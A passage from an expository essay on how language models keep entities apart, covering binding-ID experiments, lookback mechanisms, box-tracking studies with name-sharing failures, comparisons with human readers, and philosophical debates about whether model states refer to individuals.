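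## How language models keep entities apart

The problem of the identical cups can also arise in a written story. Suppose two women called Maria work in the same office. The taller Maria puts her key in the red box, and the shorter Maria puts hers in the blue box. After lunch, the taller Maria moves her key to the green box, and a colleague takes the key out of the blue box. Where is the taller Maria's key?

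It is in the green box. A reader who attached each fact to the words "Maria" and "key" would end up with one woman and one key, and could not tell which box the key was in. The reader has to link each key to the right woman (attribute binding) and follow the keys as they move (entity tracking). Language models can do much of both, and researchers partly understand how.

### Matching markers

Much of this research starts from an experiment by Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They told language models that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked which city Bob lives in. Training can't have taught the models where this Bob lives, so they must get it from the text. According to Feng and Steinhardt, a model does this as follows:

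1. It gives each pair of a person and a country its own marker, called a binding ID. The marker is the same whoever the person is and whatever the country is.
2. It adds one vector for the first marker to its activity at "Alice", and a matching vector to its activity at "France". It does the same for Bob and Thailand with the second marker.
3. When the question mentions Bob, it looks for the country whose marker matches his.
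4. It finds Thailand and answers "Bangkok".

If country $a$ belongs to pair $k$, the model's activity at the country's name is roughly

$$f(a) + b(k),$$

where $f(a)$ depends only on the country and $b(k)$ only on the pair. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two markers, $b(1) - b(0)$, by averaging over many texts. They then added this difference at the first country and subtracted it at the second, which should swap the markers and leave the countries alone. They did the same for the people. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B, a model of that time, still answered in line with the original text.

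| Markers swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The people's | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of markers swapped the model's answers, and swapping both sets restored the original answers, because each person's marker again matched the right country's. Adding random vectors of the same size changed almost nothing. The model therefore uses the markers to answer.

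The markers also work across different subject matter. In texts about three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the markers with ones from texts about coloured shapes. The model was right 71% of the time, compared with 88% when the markers came from the same kind of text and 33% for guessing. They also found a question-answering task in which the model didn't use markers of this kind.

### Looking back to where something was introduced

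Later research filled in how a model gets from a marker to an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied stories about two characters who can't see what the other is doing. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Prakash and colleagues argue that the model works out the answer in these steps:

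1. It marks Bob, the bottle and the beer as the first character, object and drink, and Carla, the cup and the coffee as the second.
2. At the word "coffee", it brings together the markers for Carla, the cup and the second drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it looks back for the place where their markers occur together, and fetches the marker "second drink".
4. It uses that marker to look back again, and fetches the word "coffee".

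They tested the last two steps with a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They copied the activity at the end of the second story's question into the same place in the original. Copying from a late layer of Llama-3-70B made the model answer "tea". Copying from a range of earlier layers made it answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Beer is the first drink in the original story, so the activity in those earlier layers evidently encoded "first drink" rather than a particular drink.

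With only two characters, "first" and "second" are enough. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that order of mention becomes unreliable in longer lists. One of their examples says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second text says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. If they copy the model's activity from the end of the second text into the first, the new answer depends on what that activity contains:

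| What the copied activity contains | New answer |
|---|---|
| Order of mention ("the second pair") | jam |
| The name in the question ("Ann's pair") | ale |
| A pointer to the answer ("the place where it says pie") | pie |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found all three mechanisms in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion weights. In lists of 20 groups, order of mention determined the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Wrong answers there often came from a nearby group. For one small model, a formula combining the three mechanisms matched the model's predictions with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula using only order of mention scored 0.44, lower than one that treated every answer as equally likely.

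This limits the earlier accounts but doesn't overturn them. The model still marks entities and looks back for them, but it uses several kinds of marker at once. Which kind it relies on matters for the two Marias, because they share a name and order of mention could still keep them apart. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave everybody in a list a different name, so their experiments don't show which marker a model would rely on when two people share a name.

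### Objects that move between boxes

Unlike the work described above, *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster, 2023) tests what happens when things change. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to 12 changes, such as putting a watch into box 1 or moving an apple from box 0 to box 1. The model must then give the final contents of each box. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) explains that scores need to be split by how many changes affect the box in question, because a model can copy the answer for an unchanged box from the opening list.

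In Kim and Schuster's experiments, models trained only on ordinary text failed to track entities, even with 175 billion weights. The first model to succeed was GPT-3.5, which had also trained on a lot of code. In the 2024 study, smaller models with 7 or 13 billion weights tracked entities well if they had trained on large amounts of code.

In this test, CodeLlama-13B apparently gathers what the text says about a box only after the question names that box. It doesn't appear to keep a table of the boxes up to date as it reads, as someone doing the test with pencil and paper probably would. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for such a table by training probes on the model's activity just before it named the contents of a box. The probes were right about whether an object was in that box almost 90% of the time, against 50% for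 guessing. But probes for where every object was, including objects in other boxes, were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% for guessing.

The equivalence test allows this for a system that can go back to its past inputs. But the way CodeLlama handles removals could lead to errors when two objects share a name. When the text says to remove the jar from box 2, the model tags the word "jar", and the tag makes it less likely to mention a jar in *any* box. This always gives the right answer in Kim and Schuster's test because each name there belongs to only one object.

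Tang and colleagues therefore wrote texts in which it wouldn't. In one, box 0 and box 3 each contain a pill, and somebody removes the one in box 0. The table shows how often each model left out an object that was still in the box.

| What happens in the text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody removes an object with the same name from another box | 56% | 27% |
| The text says to remove an object from a box it isn't in | 84% | 49% |
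| Somebody removes an object and then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag brought the missing pill back in almost three quarters of the failures, so the tag seems to cause most of them. The texts call both pills "the pill", which a reader could take to mean a single pill, so they are slightly unfair to the models. The second row is also hard to judge, because a reader might think the writer had named the wrong box. Even so, this is good evidence that a model can score well on a tracking test while tracking names rather than the things they name. If a model treated the two Marias' keys the same way, then when the colleague emptied the blue box, it would also treat the key in the green box as gone.

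### Longer stories and newer models

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, thought the boxes test was more like running a program than like reading. They instead wrote short stories in which someone tidies her room and moves things such as a key, a scarf and a photo between a drawer, a bag, a basket and a box. They gave the stories to 48 people and a range of models.

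People asked to name where an object ended up were right 87.2% of the time when the story had one object that stayed put, and 65.0% of the time when it had three objects that moved. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion weights each, were almost always right, even with four objects in four places. When the task was only to choose between two endings, a model with 410 million weights did about as well as people.

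The comparison with people somewhat favors the models, because people had 40 seconds to read each story and apparently answered from memory, while a transformer still has the whole story available when it answers. The result for the smallest models may also overstate how well they track objects. In some examples, the wrong ending takes the object out of a container that the story never mentioned, so a model could reject that ending without tracking anything.

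These stories also never contain two objects with the same name, so a model could make CodeLlama's mistake about the pills and still get every answer right. Drożdż and Heilbron didn't look for the point where the two large models start to fail, and both models date from 2024. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how well today's best models handle dozens of changes.

Long sequences are probably harder. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama marks a removal in two places, at the object's name and at the box's number. The mark at the box's number is more useful, because the model could use it to identify which pill was removed, but it weakens as the text describes more changes. The model uses the mark at the name, which lasts better. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing out intermediate steps helps because it breaks a long story into short stretches. This also helped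 in Liu and Lee's shell game.

### Temporary labels and lasting knowledge

A marker such as "second character" describes a role, like "the bee I am attacking" in Pengi. Pengi's role could pass from one bee to another, but the second character a story mentions remains the second. Within one text, the marker can therefore stay with a single individual even as everything the text says about her changes, much as an object file stays with its object.

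A model can give the same marker to a different entity in the next text, much as a cloakroom reuses its tickets. Ticket 2 identifies one coat tonight and another tomorrow, and the attendant can return every coat without a catalogue of all the coats in town. A marker only needs to differ from the other markers in use. Feng and Steinhardt found that a model mixed up entities when they moved two markers too close together.

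Language models also have knowledge that outlasts a single text. A model can say in any conversation that Derek Jeter played for the New York Yankees, because training has stored this fact in its weights. Kevin Meng and colleagues located and edited such facts in 2022. This stored knowledge is closer to a lasting catalogue of individuals, and it goes well beyond the classifier of Jeter pictures that Marcus and Davis described.

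But the information a model's weights store about a person may be tied more to a name and a typical setting than to the person. Suppose a story is about a plumber in Leeds named Derek Jeter. To answer questions about him, a model has to give him his own marker and avoid attributing the baseball player's career to him. The binding experiments use made-up characters, so they don't show how well models do this.

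The weights also stay the same during a conversation. If a user mentions that her neighbour Maria has moved to Leeds, the model can use this until the conversation ends, but not the next day unless the software has saved a note. People use one memory both to keep track of a stranger through an evening and to recognise her a year later. A household robot that had to bring Anna's cup tomorrow would need at least a saved note such as "Anna's cup is on the left".

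### Do these states refer to anything?

Some philosophers would object that a model's marker for Maria isn't about a woman. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They imagined a clever octopus that listens in on two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. It learns which messages usually follow which, and eventually takes the place of one of the islanders. This works until the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to build a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't give a useful answer. On this view, a language model tracks patterns among words, and only its readers connect those words to people and keys.

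In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) defend an externalist view, on which what a system's states mean depends partly on things outside the system. They imagine a neural network, SmartCredit, that gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes that number a measure of her creditworthiness. She can't find the answer in the network's weights, and the same program could have learned to guess people's favourite films if it had been trained on other data. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer in the network's causal history, which includes millions of old cases that human assessors had scored.

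Cappelen and Dever build on Saul Kripke's theory of names. According to Kripke, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because people gave him that name and others passed it on, down to speakers today who may know hardly anything about him. Cappelen and Dever think theories like this are too centred on humans and adapt them to AI. If that works for language models, a model's "Derek Jeter" could refer to the baseball player because the text it learned from goes back, writer by writer, to people who had watched him play.

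The octopus example doesn't refute this, because someone can refer to a thing without being able to deal with it. A person who has only heard of bears would be just as bad at giving advice, but she can still ask what a bear is. But a printed encyclopedia also has the right causal history, and few people would say that the book itself refers to Jeter, rather than the people who wrote it. So Cappelen and Dever's side has to explain what a system must do with a word, beyond inheriting it, for the system itself to refer to something with it.

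This dispute doesn't affect whether a system needs to keep two individuals apart. The two Marias don't exist, so nothing in a model could refer to them the way a name refers to a real woman, but "the green box" is still the right answer. The dispute doesn't affect Feng and Steinhardt's result either, since swapping the markers swaps the answers whatever the markers are about.

The dispute matters if "encoding the identity of an object" means having a state that is about that particular object. A language model may have such states for Jeter and many other real people and things if Cappelen and Dever are right, but if Bender and Koller are right, it has only states that readers can interpret that way.

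Even then, reference wouldn't enable a model to tell individuals apart. Suppose one text is about the baseball player and another about the plumber, and both say only "Derek Jeter bought a cup." On a causal theory, the name refers to a different man in each text, but a model that reads them has identical activity both times. Burge's view had a similar consequence for the robot that saw Anna's cup on Monday and Ben's on Tuesday.

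### What reasoning about objects adds

A system can distinguish individuals and still be unable to do much with the distinction. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, separates two kinds of computation that help to explain what such a system lacks. A content-specific step is reliable only because of the particular things it represents. For example, learning to label pictures of trains "train" teaches a network nothing about how to label cherries. Other steps work the same way whatever they are about. Shea's example is the inference from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies", which works equally well for any other individual animal and any other kind of bird.

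Reasoning about identity depends on general rules of inference. For example, if the taller Maria's key is the key in the green box, and that key is bent, then her key is bent. This follows from Leibniz's Law, which holds for any objects and any property. A system could never finish learning this rule separately for every key, box and kind of damage.

Shea used GPT-3 as an example of a network that handles long texts through a vast number of specific dispositions. Later experiments suggest that language models also handle some things in a more general way. The same markers work for people and for shapes. Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the names of objects in their stories with made-up words such as "kel" and "pothlard", so the models couldn't have learned in training where people keep these objects. The models' accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points.

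A general rule can still give wrong answers if it applies to the wrong things. CodeLlama's rule for removals is general in that it treats every object's name alike, but it gives correct answers only when no two objects share a name. To reason correctly about the two pills, the model would have to apply the rule to each pill rather than to the name they share.

Not every task that depends on identity requires general reasoning. A chess program can use a flag to record whether castling is still allowed, but someone had to foresee the need for that flag. A system that can apply the same steps to any individual can also answer questions nobody foresaw, such as whether the key the colleague took belongs to the taller Maria.
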